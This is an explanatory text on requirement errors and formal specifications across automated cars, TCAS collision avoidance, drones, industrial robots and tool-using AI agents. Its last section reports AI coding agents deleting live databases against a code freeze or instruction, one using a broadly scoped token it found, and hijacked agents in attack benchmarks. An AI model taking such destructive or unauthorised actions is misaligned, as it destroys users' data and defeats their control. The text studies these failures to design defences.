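*Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic, 2020) describes a program that looks for a formula describing the inputs for which a system meets its requirement. The program simulates many inputs and labels each one good or bad, depending on whether the output meets the requirement. It then tries formulas, starting with the shortest, until one separates good inputs from bad accurately enough. Next, it searches for an input that satisfies the formula but still produces a bad output. If it finds one, it adds that input to the bad examples and continues.

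Mohammadinejad and colleagues looked for an environment assumption that would keep a transmission model within limits of 4,500 rpm and 120 mph. Jin and colleagues had already shown that their own transmission model could break both limits, reaching 4,858 rpm and 155 mph. Mohammadinejad and colleagues found that the limits hold if the throttle stays below about 40 during a certain part of the run. This formula classified 98% of the 300 test runs correctly, which leaves about six errors. By their definition, an environment assumption must guarantee a good output for every input it allows, so the formula would not qualify if it allowed even one input that produces a bad output.

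In another test, Mohammadinejad and colleagues built a model whose output goes wrong if its second input turns negative within three seconds of the first. The program learned a stricter assumption, with a window of five seconds. They suggest that the training runs contained no cases between three and five seconds. The search for counterexamples could not correct this because it checks only inputs that the assumption allows, so it cannot find good inputs that were wrongly excluded.

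The method therefore tends to err on the side of caution. If engineers used it to set an operational design domain, they might keep the car off some roads it could handle. That is better than allowing it on roads it can't handle, but a company that wants to serve the excluded roads will be tempted to relax the assumption by hand.

### Learning from good and bad runs

Labels also partly answer the main objection, because people who label a run good or bad are judging what the system should do. Suppose they label the runs with smallest gaps of 12, 9 and 14 m good, and another with a smallest gap of 7 m bad. Any threshold above 7 m and up to 9 m separates the good runs from the bad one, including the 8 m in the written requirement.

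Now suppose the bad run's smallest gap was 10 m, at a speed of 20 m/s. No fixed minimum distance can accept the good run with a 9 m gap and reject this one, so the template itself must be wrong. If the good runs had speeds of 8, 5 and 10 m/s at their closest points, their time gaps were 1.5, 1.8 and 1.4 seconds, while the bad run's was 0.5 seconds. A rule that requires a gap of at least one second accepts all the good runs and rejects the bad one.

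A program that only fits numbers to the distance template could never find this rule, because it would also have to learn the formula's structure. The program of Mohammadinejad and colleagues learns structure, and *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data* (Saveri and Bortolussi, 2024) describes another that does. Saveri and Bortolussi built a database of millions of formulas, arranged so that formulas with similar meanings are close together. Their program searches it for a formula that gives regular runs high robustness and anomalous runs low robustness, relative to the spread within each group. The program needs only a fixed set of recordings, not a simulator.

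With so many formulas to choose from, some will fit by chance. Suppose a database contains a million formulas that have nothing to do with safety, and each is true of a random half of all runs. Each has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of sorting 20 labelled runs perfectly, so the database will probably contain about one that does. Engineers therefore need enough labelled runs, and they need to check that the learned formula makes physical sense.

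Bad runs are hard to obtain. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, point out that collecting them for autonomous vehicles and medical devices may be impractical or put people at risk. Good runs alone do not determine a formula, because the formula "true" fits them all. One remedy in their survey is to look for the strictest formula up to a certain length. In the gap example, this again gives a minimum gap of 9 m, so a harmless run with a gap of 8.9 m would count as a violation. Simulators can supply bad runs without hurting anyone, but only the kinds they can reproduce.

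Language models can also supply a formula's structure by translating the text of the law. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) lists one such system, TR2MTL, a 2024 framework that turns traffic rules into temporal logic. A mistranslation would be a requirement error, so someone would still have to check the formulas, for instance against recorded traffic.

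### Checking traffic rules against human drivers

Researchers have checked handwritten formulas this way. A high violation rate can mean that many drivers break the law or that the formula misstates it.

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, 2020) wrote formulas for traffic rules on German motorways, drawing on the national traffic regulations, an international convention, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They then checked the formulas against several-second recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles.

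| Rule | Vehicles that broke it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 37% |
| Obey the speed limit | 22% |
| Do not brake hard without reason | 5% |
| Do not overtake on the right | 0.8% |
| Do not impede traffic | 0.2% |
| Any of the rules checked | 63% |

No vehicle broke the rules on stopping, reversing or leaving a path for ambulances, but the recordings contained no situations that would have tested those rules. Maierhofer and colleagues take the lack of violations as a sign that the rules raise no false alarms, though it does not show that they would detect a real violation.

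The figure for safe distance is surprising because the rule is lenient. It assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and almost equal braking for both cars. When both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), it requires a gap of only 11 m. With a reaction time of one second, which is closer to a human driver's, it would require 32 m.

One possible explanation is that many of these drivers were closing in on a slower vehicle before changing lanes. By the same formula, a car at 33 m/s behind a lorry at 22 m/s needs a gap of 41 m. The rule makes an exception when another car has just cut in, but none for a driver who is about to leave the lane. Adding one would reduce the violation rate, but it would also permit a close approach that becomes dangerous if the next lane is occupied. The recordings can show how often drivers get this close before changing lanes, but not whether the rule should allow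 it.

The published formula for the braking rule contains an error. It defines unnecessary braking with an if-then statement, roughly "if the car is slowing down, then it is slowing down too hard for the situation". Such a statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the formula counts a car that is not braking as braking unnecessarily, and almost every vehicle would break the rule. In the experiment, 95% of vehicles complied, so the researchers' program presumably used "and" instead. Anyone who ran the published formula on recorded traffic would notice the error at once.

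Maierhofer and colleagues did not conclude from the violations that their formulas needed changing. They present the rules as a way to monitor automated cars, which can react faster than people and so might comply without holding up traffic. By contrast, in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll formalised German rules for dual carriageways and used recorded driving to refine the formulas' basic terms step by step, including some that the regulations left undefined. They also found that people break the formal rules to varying degrees, but left the search for false alarms and missed violations to later work.

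In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff checked recordings from two German intersections. Almost all drivers gave way correctly, but about 10% of vehicles broke the stop-line rule. Most vehicles in the recordings never passed a stop sign, so the rate among those that did must have been above 20%. Maierhofer and colleagues explain that some drivers rolled slowly through and others stopped on the line or just after it.

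The rule's thresholds may also have contributed. A driver must stop for three seconds less than 1 m before the line. A driver who stops for three seconds 1.5 m before the line violates the formula, even though this hardly conflicts with the law's purpose.

In the same study, 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. These vehicles behaved randomly in a simulator, so the figure is not evidence about human drivers. Because recordings may lack important situations, the researchers also built test scenes by hand for every rule. The rules do not cover pedestrians, cyclists or signals from police officers.

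*Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* criticises several earlier formalisations, including that of the German motorway rules, for not verifying that they would benefit real automated driving systems. Violation rates alone cannot verify this, because a violation can result from bad driving or a bad formula. Someone has to review a sample of the violations to determine the cause of each.

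The rates are more directly useful for testing environment assumptions. Gressenbuch and Althoff note in *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules* that predictions of other road users' behaviour rely heavily on the assumption that they obey the law. When someone breaks a rule, the prediction fails and may endanger the automated car. Gressenbuch and Althoff trained neural networks to predict such violations from recorded motorway traffic, using measures of how close each driver is to breaking a rule.

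### Crash reports as examples of bad driving

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few crashes, but road safety agencies have written descriptions of many. *The Case for Negative Data* (Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such descriptions help a model judge what reasonable driving is.

One study used a language model to rewrite 1,400 NHTSA crash reports, each from the point of view of one driver. It then converted these and ordinary driving logs into a common format that describes the road, the obstacles and what the driver did. When the study's system receives a new scene and a proposed action, such as "merge left", it retrieves the most similar past cases. GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and text, then labels the action as unsafe, reasonable, or merely safe, meaning legal and harmless but not what a reasonable driver would choose.

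People had labelled 1,275 combinations of scene and action, with 425 in each class. The table gives the share of reasonable and unsafe actions that the model labelled correctly.

| Past cases available to the model | Reasonable actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 72% |
| Driving logs only | 27% | 68% |
| Driving logs and crash reports | 53% | 50% |

With the crash reports, the model recognised about 120 more reasonable actions than the model that had no past cases, but it also missed about 90 more unsafe ones. Those extra misses outweigh the gain because the system is meant to veto dangerous manoeuvres.

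Patrikar and colleagues found that many of the missed dangers arose when the retrieved crash reports did not closely resemble the scene. The model seemed to treat the lack of a matching crash as a sign that the action was safe. They expect a larger collection of reports to help, and suggest prompting the model to work through possible failures when there is no close match. A version that also considered alternative actions before answering labelled 24% of unsafe actions as reasonable, down from 36%.

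The system produces a label for each case rather than a formula, so engineers cannot prove anything about it or extract a threshold from it. Patrikar and colleagues call it workshop-stage work and say it may be too slow to run in a moving car. They see a more immediate use in reviewing driving software offline. Engineers could at least use disagreements between the model and a written rule to choose which cases to examine.

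### From simulated models to deployed fleets

Jin and colleagues, like Mohammadinejad and colleagues, mined requirements and assumptions from simulated models, while the traffic-rule studies used recordings of human drivers. Yamaguchi and Kaga, who worked at Toyota, and their colleagues came closer to production with *Combining Requirement Mining, Software Model Checking and Simulation-Based Verification* (2016), which presented a combined method for industrial automotive systems and used an issue in a sensor-calibration module as an example. But checking a software module is still different from mining the logs of thousands of robotaxis.

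With fleet logs, the program can't generate a run that breaks its formula and can only detect one after it happens. Suppose *p* is the smallest gap in *n* past trips, and all trips are independent and alike. The next trip is as likely as any of the others to have the smallest gap, so it breaks the formula with probability 1/(*n* + 1). That is one in four after three trips and about one in a million after a million trips, but there is still a 50% chance that the next million trips will include a smaller gap.

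A company that automatically lowered *p* after every new minimum would never record a lasting violation, however close its cars came to others. The safer course is to keep the written requirement fixed and have engineers review each new minimum. That is less work than it sounds, because the expected number of new minima in *n* trips is

$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n \approx \ln n + 0.58$$

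which is about 14 for a million trips. A company with 1,000 templates would have about 14,000 cases to review, most of them from the first few thousand trips. The count would have to start again after a major software update.

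## Robots, drones and aircraft collision avoidance

The same kind of monitoring has also helped reveal requirement errors in machines that don't use the road. One of the fullest records concerns TCAS II, the system that warns airliner crews of an impending collision and advises them how to avoid it. In the early 1990s, a group led by Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, wrote its requirements in a formal language. A later version, 7.0, which Europe began to require in 2000, contained two requirement errors. Because TCAS follows a published standard, analysts could see both errors in the rules instead of inferring them from what aircraft did.

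### The rule for reversing an advisory

TCAS works independently of air traffic control. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates whether any will come too close. At high altitude, the crew gets a first alert about 48 seconds before the closest approach. At about 35 seconds, the crew gets a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate over a data link so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

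The pilots still have to fly the manoeuvre, and sometimes a crew does the opposite. Both aircraft may then descend together. Version 7.0 was the first that could reverse the advisories between two equipped aircraft in such a case. The German accident investigators list the conditions in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

1. Reversing must increase the predicted vertical distance at the closest approach, to more than 100 ft (30 m).
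2. The aircraft must already be more than 100 ft apart in the new direction.
3. At least 9 seconds must have passed since the first advisory.
4. At least 4 seconds must remain.

The designers wanted to avoid frequent reversals, which would have undermined pilots' trust in TCAS. But the second condition blocks a reversal in one of the situations that most need it. Before a descending crew can get an advisory to climb, the other aircraft must be at least 100 ft below them. An aircraft that starts 50 ft above them takes 22.5 seconds to get there if it descends 400 ft per minute faster than they do, and never gets there if both descend at the same rate.

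According to *SIR Final Report* (Chabert, 2004), another obstacle was that only the unit with the lower transponder address could start a reversal, even if the other unit had calculated that one was necessary.

The logic also relied on a false environment assumption, that crews would follow their advisories, even though reversals were meant for crews that did not. *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, by Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, explains that each unit predicted its own aircraft's path on this assumption. When a crew disobeyed, the original advisory therefore still appeared, on that crew's aircraft, to solve the conflict.

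### From prediction to near misses

EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, started a project in January 2000 to monitor version 7.0. Its analysts identified twelve potential problems and investigated six. Early that year, simulations showed that some reversals would come too late or not at all. The analysts estimated from about 600,000 flight hours of French radar data that one encounter leading to a reversal would occur every two months in French airspace alone. They proposed a first correction in 2000, before anyone had observed the fault in service.

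On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided near Yaizu. One crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb, while the other crew descended as TCAS advised. The last-second evasive manoeuvre injured about 100 people. Zeitlin and colleagues think TCAS might have prevented the near miss by reversing its advisories.

European monitoring found the same pattern in Belgium that July. A climbing aircraft had passed its assigned altitude, and its crew then descended against an advisory to climb, while the other crew descended as advised. When Chabert replayed the radar data through version 7.0, the reversal came one second before the closest approach. Even a model pilot takes 2.5 seconds to start responding to a reversal, so it came too late to help. The aircraft passed with 108 ft of vertical separation.

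By about 2006, analysts knew of twelve such events, eight in Europe, three in the United States and the one in Japan. Most were found only because someone was looking for them. Zeitlin and colleagues report that every monitoring programme designed to detect these events had found some.

The true number of events was probably much higher. One large European airline had two in 14 months, or about 423,000 flight hours. Scaled up to Europe's 12.5 million flight hours a year, that rate gives about 59 events a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to more than 200. Zeitlin and colleagues put the chance that an event ends in a collision at 0.46%, which implies roughly one collision every four years.

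### What the logic did at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 were flying at 36,000 ft on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. They collided, and all 71 people on board died.

| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | | Controller tells crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | Advisory to descend; crew complies | Advisory to climb; crew descends |
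| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction |
| 22 | Advisory to descend faster | |
| 13 | Crew reports the TCAS descent; controller misses it | |
| 8 | | Advisory to climb faster |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft |

The aircraft stayed at nearly the same altitude as each other while descending, so the conditions for a reversal were never met. Chabert concludes that "TCAS operated according to its specification" but that the reversal logic did not achieve its purpose. This is a requirement error by the test used for the 20 m pedestrian rule.

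The BFU gives two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending after the advisory to climb. It adds that the air navigation company had tolerated a single controller working at night, and that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The error in the reversal logic did not start the conflict, and the BFU does not list that logic as a cause.

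A reversal might still have prevented the collision. It would have directed the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to descend, which the Tupolev was already doing. Only the Boeing's crew would have had to change direction, and they had followed both earlier advisories. In EUROCONTROL's pilot model, a crew responds to a reversal after 2.5 seconds and accelerates upwards at 0.35 g until the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 ft per minute. If the aircraft had been descending at the same rate, it would be about 500 ft higher after 15 seconds than if it had kept descending, but only about 35 ft higher after 5 seconds. The outcome would therefore have depended on how early the reversal came, and Chabert says only that the correction could have helped.

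TCAS also contributed in another way. According to the BFU, the controller's late instruction would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level. That is a poor argument for removing TCAS. In Chabert's simulations of European traffic, it prevented about 98% of near-collisions if both crews complied and about 81% if one crew did not. (A near-collision here means passing within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically.)

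The Tupolev's crew had received two conflicting instructions, and their written rules ranked them in the wrong order. The aircraft's operations manual treated lookout and air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. The TCAS manufacturer's guide told pilots to follow advisories but also called the system a "backup" to air traffic control. The BFU concludes that the only acceptable rule is that crews always follow the advisory. Correcting the software would not have removed this requirement error, because it was in documents written for people.

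### Nearly sixteen years to a remedy

The correction proposed in 2000 let a unit detect that its own crew was disobeying. But only the unit with the lower address could start a reversal, so the correction worked in half of the cases. Changing the address rule might have caused problems with aircraft that still had older versions. By 2004, Chabert's team had instead let the unit with the lower address also reverse the advisories if repeated predictions showed the two aircraft meeting at the same altitude, whichever crew had disobeyed. The team also relaxed the 100 ft condition.

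Researchers in Europe and the United States then tested the change on millions of simulated encounters. Zeitlin and colleagues report that it cut near-collisions by 46% in a set of encounters designed to provoke the fault. The reduction was only 24% at the lowest altitudes, because advisories there come 15 to 20 seconds before the closest approach and leave little time to detect that a crew is not following them. The old logic was slightly safer if more than about 99% of crews complied, but in recordings from the Boston area, most crews did not respond promptly and correctly.

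Standards bodies approved the new version in 2008, according to *TCAS II version 7.1*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary. The EU published its mandate in December 2011. New aircraft had to comply from March 2012 and existing ones from December 2015, according to Honeywell Aerospace's *Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) Change 7.1*. The later deadline came nearly 16 years after the prediction, whereas Waymo updated its own fleet within eight weeks of the first known school bus event. A change to TCAS has to work with every other equipped aircraft, and thousands of operators have to install it.

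The delay carried a serious risk. In *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1*, Chabert and Drévillon (2008) estimated that the two errors in version 7.0 would together cause one collision every three years in Europe. They considered this more than 25 times the tolerable rate, and expected version 7.1 to reduce it to one every 12 years. Europe had no collisions between airliners from the Überlingen collision to the end of 2011. At the estimated rate, the chance of this was about 4%. The estimate was based on few events and may have been too high, or crews may have followed advisories more often after Überlingen.

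### A misread instruction

The second error was in the wording of an advisory. When an aircraft is climbing or descending towards another, the crew often only needs to slow the climb or descent. The version before 7.0 announced this as "Reduce climb" or "Reduce descent", and some pilots heard only "climb" or "descend". Version 7.0 replaced both with "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which omits the direction. Some cockpit displays were also misleading.

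Airlines' flight data showed that crews responded the wrong way to nearly 5% of collision avoidance advisories to reduce vertical speed. In 2003, an Airbus A320 over France was climbing to 26,000 ft at 3,300 ft per minute when an advisory called for slowing the climb to 1,000 ft per minute. The crew instead increased it to more than 6,000 ft per minute and overshot their altitude by 1,200 ft. They passed another A320 with a separation of 300 ft vertically and 0.8 nautical miles horizontally. In a simulation where the crew slowed the climb as intended, the other aircraft needed no advisory.

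In this event, TCAS issued the message its specification required. The error was the assumption that pilots would understand it. The designers had introduced the new wording to fix an earlier misunderstanding. Better training helped, but the Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reports that European specialists did not find it sufficient. Version 7.1 uses "Level off, level off", which calls for a manoeuvre pilots already know. This sometimes requires a larger change than necessary, but pilots cannot easily mistake it for an instruction to climb faster.

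### Testing drones against their manuals

Researchers at Purdue University looked for errors in drone autopilots by comparing the software with its own documentation. Kim, Ozmen and colleagues (2021), in *PGFUZZ*, studied three widely used open-source autopilots: ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi. From manuals and comments in the code, they extracted 56 policies and translated them by hand into temporal logic. One ArduPilot policy allows the parachute to open only if the motors are armed, the drone is not performing a flip or other acrobatics, it is not climbing, and it is above a minimum altitude *m*:

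$$G\big(\textit{parachute} \rightarrow \textit{armed} \wedge \neg\textit{acrobatic} \wedge \neg\textit{climbing} \wedge h > m\big)$$

The program PGFuzz varies the pilot's commands, the autopilot's settings and conditions such as wind in a simulator. After each change, it calculates how close the drone is to violating the policy, a measure similar to robustness in signal temporal logic. It saves and reuses changes that bring the drone closer to a violation. For the parachute policy, it found a violation by increasing the throttle and then opening the parachute while the drone was climbing. ArduPilot allowed this because it checked only the altitude before a manual release.

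PGFuzz found 156 previously unknown bugs in 48 hours, and developers acknowledged 106 of them. Inputs chosen at random from the full range of possibilities found 36.

| Cause | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Software does not check that a setting is within its valid range | 84 |
| The valid range itself is wrong | 41 |
| Feature works incorrectly | 23 |
| Documented feature is missing | 8 |

The 41 wrong ranges, about a quarter of the total, are the closest to requirement errors. For example, ArduPilot's documentation allowed the setting that limits how fast the drone can roll to be anywhere from 0 to 1,080, but values below 100 could make the drone unstable and cause a crash. The parachute bug is different because the written policy was right and the software did not follow it.

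ArduPilot's developers declined for the time being to add most of the missing range checks. They said that users are responsible for choosing valid values and that the checks might use too much of the small onboard computers' memory. This approach relies on the environment assumption that users stay within the documented ranges, and it offers no protection when a documented range is wrong.

Like any test against written requirements, PGFuzz treats its policies as correct, so it would miss a minimum parachute altitude set too low. The 41 wrong ranges were found because they conflicted with other policies, such as one requiring the drone to hold its altitude. Kim and colleagues also reconciled some conflicting policies while writing the formulas, but did not count these conflicts as bugs.

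### Checking more than software crashes

Testers commonly feed a robot's software malformed data to see whether the program crashes. This can miss cases where the program keeps running while the robot does something dangerous. In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues (2021) therefore also checked invariants, which are conditions that must always hold, such as a speed limit. They replayed recorded runs with altered messages and looked for violations.

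For an unmanned ground vehicle, 22 of the 27 bugs showed up only in the invariant checks. Across all nine systems in the study's table, the figure is 38 of 75. That total is approximate because the study's text gives different numbers for two of the systems. The ground vehicle was the only one of the five proprietary systems whose developers had supplied a concrete safety specification. Excluding this vehicle, the figure is 16 of 48. A better specification may have let the testers find more violations, but one vehicle is too few to establish that.

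Most systems the team had tested over the years had no testable safety specification, so the testers derived simple invariants from functional documents or from normal behaviour. For example, they might flag any gap between messages three times as long as the longest normal gap. This is a basic form of requirement mining and has the same weakness if the normal behaviour is unsafe.

Engineers can make errors even when turning a simple speed limit into a check. ArduPilot sometimes kept a drone's speed in each of two horizontal directions below the limit while its overall speed exceeded it. With a limit of 5 m/s, a drone moving at 4.5 m/s both north and east passes a check on each direction, but its overall speed is √(4.5² + 4.5²) ≈ 6.4 m/s. Negative speed commands caused violations in several systems. For example, a check that the commanded speed is less than 5 m/s accepts −20 m/s, which would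 send a ground robot backwards at 20 m/s.

Zizyte and colleagues also found that a robot built to assist people could hit itself with its own arm. They reported the bug, but the developers did not fix it. The collision later happened in use, violating a sound safety rule and damaging the tool at the end of the arm beyond repair.

### Force limits for industrial robots

An industrial robot could also injure someone while obeying its safety rule. Suppose a rule limits the force with which an arm may press against a person to 100 N, roughly the weight of 10 kg. Through a flat pad of 10 cm², that force produces a pressure of 10 N/cm². If the arm holds a screwdriver with a tip of 0.1 cm², the same force produces 1,000 N/cm² and could pierce the skin. The rule uses force as a proxy for injury, but the risk of injury also depends on the tool's contact area.

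ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, limits pressure as well as force, with different values for different parts of the body. In 2025, ISO incorporated much of it into a revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The revision also added cybersecurity requirements and replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because safety depends on the tool, the workpiece and the task as well as the arm. For example, an arm that is safe with a foam gripper needs a new assessment if the gripper is replaced with a screwdriver.

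## Writing constraints for general AI agents

A general AI agent is a language model connected to programs, called tools, that let it browse the web, run code, send messages or spend money. A robot arm needs a new assessment when someone changes its gripper, but a general AI agent may use different tools in every task. At each step, the model outputs a tool call, other software runs it, and the result goes back to the model. That software can check the call against a formal requirement before running it.

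### How a rule for an agent works

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a rule language and tested it on both software agents and automated driving. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check, and a response to enforce if all the conditions are true. For example, one rule requires a banking assistant to ask the user before transferring money to someone who is not a family member. Other possible responses are stopping the task, carrying out a fixed action, and telling the language model to reconsider its plan.

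Wang and colleagues wrote rules by hand for three kinds of agent. With the rules on, an agent controlling a robot arm carried out no hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, in any of ten categories. Without them, it had carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category. The rules also lowered its success rate on safe tasks from 59% to 54%. A car running Baidu's Apollo software obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. A coding agent given 750 risky requests tried to run code in 422 cases, and a rule flagged 333 of them. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs in the user's place and let 58 through as harmless.

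Fixed rules suit a general agent less well, because the same payment can be correct in one task and theft in another. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, therefore have a language model write a new policy for each task. It normally sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so text planted on a web page cannot influence it. If the user asks for a refund to whoever sent money last week, the policy is roughly

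$$\textit{list\_transactions} \cdot \textit{send\_money}$$

where the dot means "then". The policy also checks that the recipient and the amount match a transaction from the past week, and a separate program blocks any call that doesn't fit.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, check the whole record of a run. Their rules come from the written instructions in "skills", which are add-on packages for agents. One rule is that an agent may use a file *x* only if it has validated the file at some earlier moment, written here as *P*:

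$$G\big(\textit{use}(x) \rightarrow P\,\textit{valid}(x)\big)$$

In 152 runs, VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations and raised 8 false alarms on the 80 harmless runs. AgentSpec caught 34 violations, partly because it checks each action when the agent proposes it and can miss evidence from earlier in the run.

### What the evaluations measure

Most of these figures measure how reliably a system enforces the rules it receives. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) points out that enforcement frameworks assume the specification is complete and correct, and faithfully enforce a flawed one.

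The handwritten collision rule in AgentSpec's driving test takes effect when a vehicle ahead is closer than 10 m, and it sets a following distance of 10 m. Under the RSS formula, with the values from the earlier example, a car needs 15.7 m when both cars travel at 10 m/s and 83 m at 30 m/s. Apollo's planner may add its own margin, but passing eight scenarios does not establish that 10 m is enough at other speeds.

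Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules, and some of the mistakes were plainly requirement errors. Its rule against unsafe pouring banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Its collision rule made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. Newer models would probably avoid these particular mistakes, but the policies that 2026 models wrote for Sapien still contained false assumptions. For example, one policy searched for "London Luxury Hotel" in a database that listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

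The security test of Sapien examines the rules themselves. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, then checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short tasks, the policies ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks. On 212 attacks in longer tasks, they ruled out 65%, twice as many as a simple list of permitted tools did. In the other 75 cases, a hijacked agent could achieve the attacker's goal while obeying the policy, so the policy contained a requirement error. The test covers only goals that researchers thought of, and Tiffany and colleagues wrote the goals for the longer tasks themselves.

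Reading a policy carefully can also reveal errors. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines the customer-service policies in τ²-bench, a benchmark with airline and retail tasks. For each clause, Cao asked whether it covered the situation, dealt with edge cases, combined clearly with other clauses, and relied on anything unstated. Cao found 17 loopholes this way before looking at any agent's behaviour. They affected seven of the 50 airline tasks but none of the retail tasks, because the retail software rejected the ambiguous actions.

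### Wrong rules and disobeyed rules

Choi and colleagues distinguish between an agent that breaks its written policy and one that violates the organisation's intent by following that policy. In one of their examples, an airline's policy offers compensation to passengers who complain about a delay and want to change or cancel their flight. The airline meant to compensate passengers whether or not they wanted to change or cancel, so an agent that follows the text wrongly refuses some of them compensation.

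Li and colleagues found both kinds of failure in 216 runs with published skills, and 34 of the runs broke a policy. NVIDIA's instructions set no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors. Databricks' instructions required agents to stop if a required program was out of date, but an agent continued anyway.

According to Fortune (2025), a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live company database in July 2025 during a "code and action freeze", which prohibited any change to live systems. The freeze would have protected the data if the agent had obeyed it.

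In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata) describes an accident on 26 February 2026 that is harder to classify. He was using the coding agent Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records everything it manages in a "state file". The file was still on his old computer, so Terraform treated his existing infrastructure as missing and began to create duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

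He then copied an archive from the old computer for comparison. The agent unpacked it, replacing the current state file with the old one, and then ran Terraform's "destroy" command. The old file listed the live platform for his online courses, so Terraform deleted the platform, including its database and automatic backups. Amazon's cloud service restored the data 24 hours later.

In Jackson and Zave's terms, the requirement R was that the live platform must survive, and the specification S was to destroy whatever the state file listed. S achieves R only under the environment assumption E that the file lists nothing but duplicates, which became false when the agent unpacked the archive. Grigorev's instruction was sound, but the agent disobeyed it. The agent's permissions, however, contained a requirement error, because they allowed it to destroy live infrastructure without approval.

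An April 2026 accident at the software company PocketOS also involved excessive permissions. Gizmochina reports that a coding agent working in a test environment found an access token in a separate file and used it to delete the live database and its backups. The AI Incident Database describes the token as "broadly scoped". According to Cape Argus' *AI Coding Agent Cursor Deletes PocketOS Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent later wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything and that it should have asked first. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the token's permissions are documented.

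### Assumptions and priorities

Software can monitor an assumption if someone has stated it precisely. For instance, before Terraform destroys anything, a program could compare the state file with a list of live resources and block the deletion if they overlap. Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage, which makes the assumption more likely to hold but does not check it. Assumptions also become outdated. *CAPE* (2025) calls it "specification drift" when policies fall behind changes in workflows, regulations or products.

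Engineers also need to rank rules that can conflict. AgentSpec's published definition applies the response of every rule that fires, without ranking the rules. The airline policy in τ²-bench prohibits changes to basic economy flights but lets those passengers upgrade their cabin, which might make the flight changeable. Cao found that agents disagreed about whether a passenger may upgrade and then change the flight. On one such task, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the benchmark's preferred answer in two of four attempts, Kimi-K2-Thinking in three and Mistral-Large-3 in one.

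Replacing an agent's model can change which rule it follows when two conflict, even if nobody edits the policy. Waymo's school bus defect appeared in a similar way, when a new prediction method changed how often two rules conflicted. Developers should retest how the agent ranks conflicting rules whenever they change the model, a tool or another rule. A model may also misapply a ranking that is written down. *SafePyramid* (2026) reports that as policies gained more layers, models' errors shifted towards exceptions and conditional rules.

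### Fallbacks and questions to people

Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian because its software treated pulling over as a suitable response to the collision. Stopping an agent can also do damage. For example, an agent moving a customer record will lose it if a monitor stops the agent after it deletes the old copy but before it saves the new one. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that Sapien prevents forbidden calls but does not ensure that the agent finishes its task. Retrying by default is no safer, as NVIDIA's missing limit showed.

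Asking a person is another common fallback, but an agent can ask too often. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, checked recorded AgentDojo runs against five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky type of action, such as a payment or deletion. The recordings contained no approvals, so the results indicate how often these rules would make an agent ask. At least one rule applied in 29% of 123 harmless runs, and in 79% of the harmless banking runs.

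Suppose a bank's agents perform 1,000 tasks a day, one of which is an attack. At those rates, about 790 tasks would prompt a question, and at most one of the questions would concern the attack. Answering them all at 30 seconds each would take more than six and a half hours. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests could easily approve the dangerous one too.

Sapien reduces the number of questions by sending a refusal back to the agent, which can try another way. The remaining questions should include the facts that matter to the decision. Grigorev saw the agent announce the "destroy" command and let it run because it sounded logical. He might have stopped it if the message had listed his live database among the items to delete. A person can still answer wrongly, as when a remote assistant's "No" sent a Waymo car past a school bus. Irreversible actions therefore also need a safeguard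 that doesn't depend on the answer. Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection, which someone must explicitly remove before deleting the database.

### Near misses and repairs

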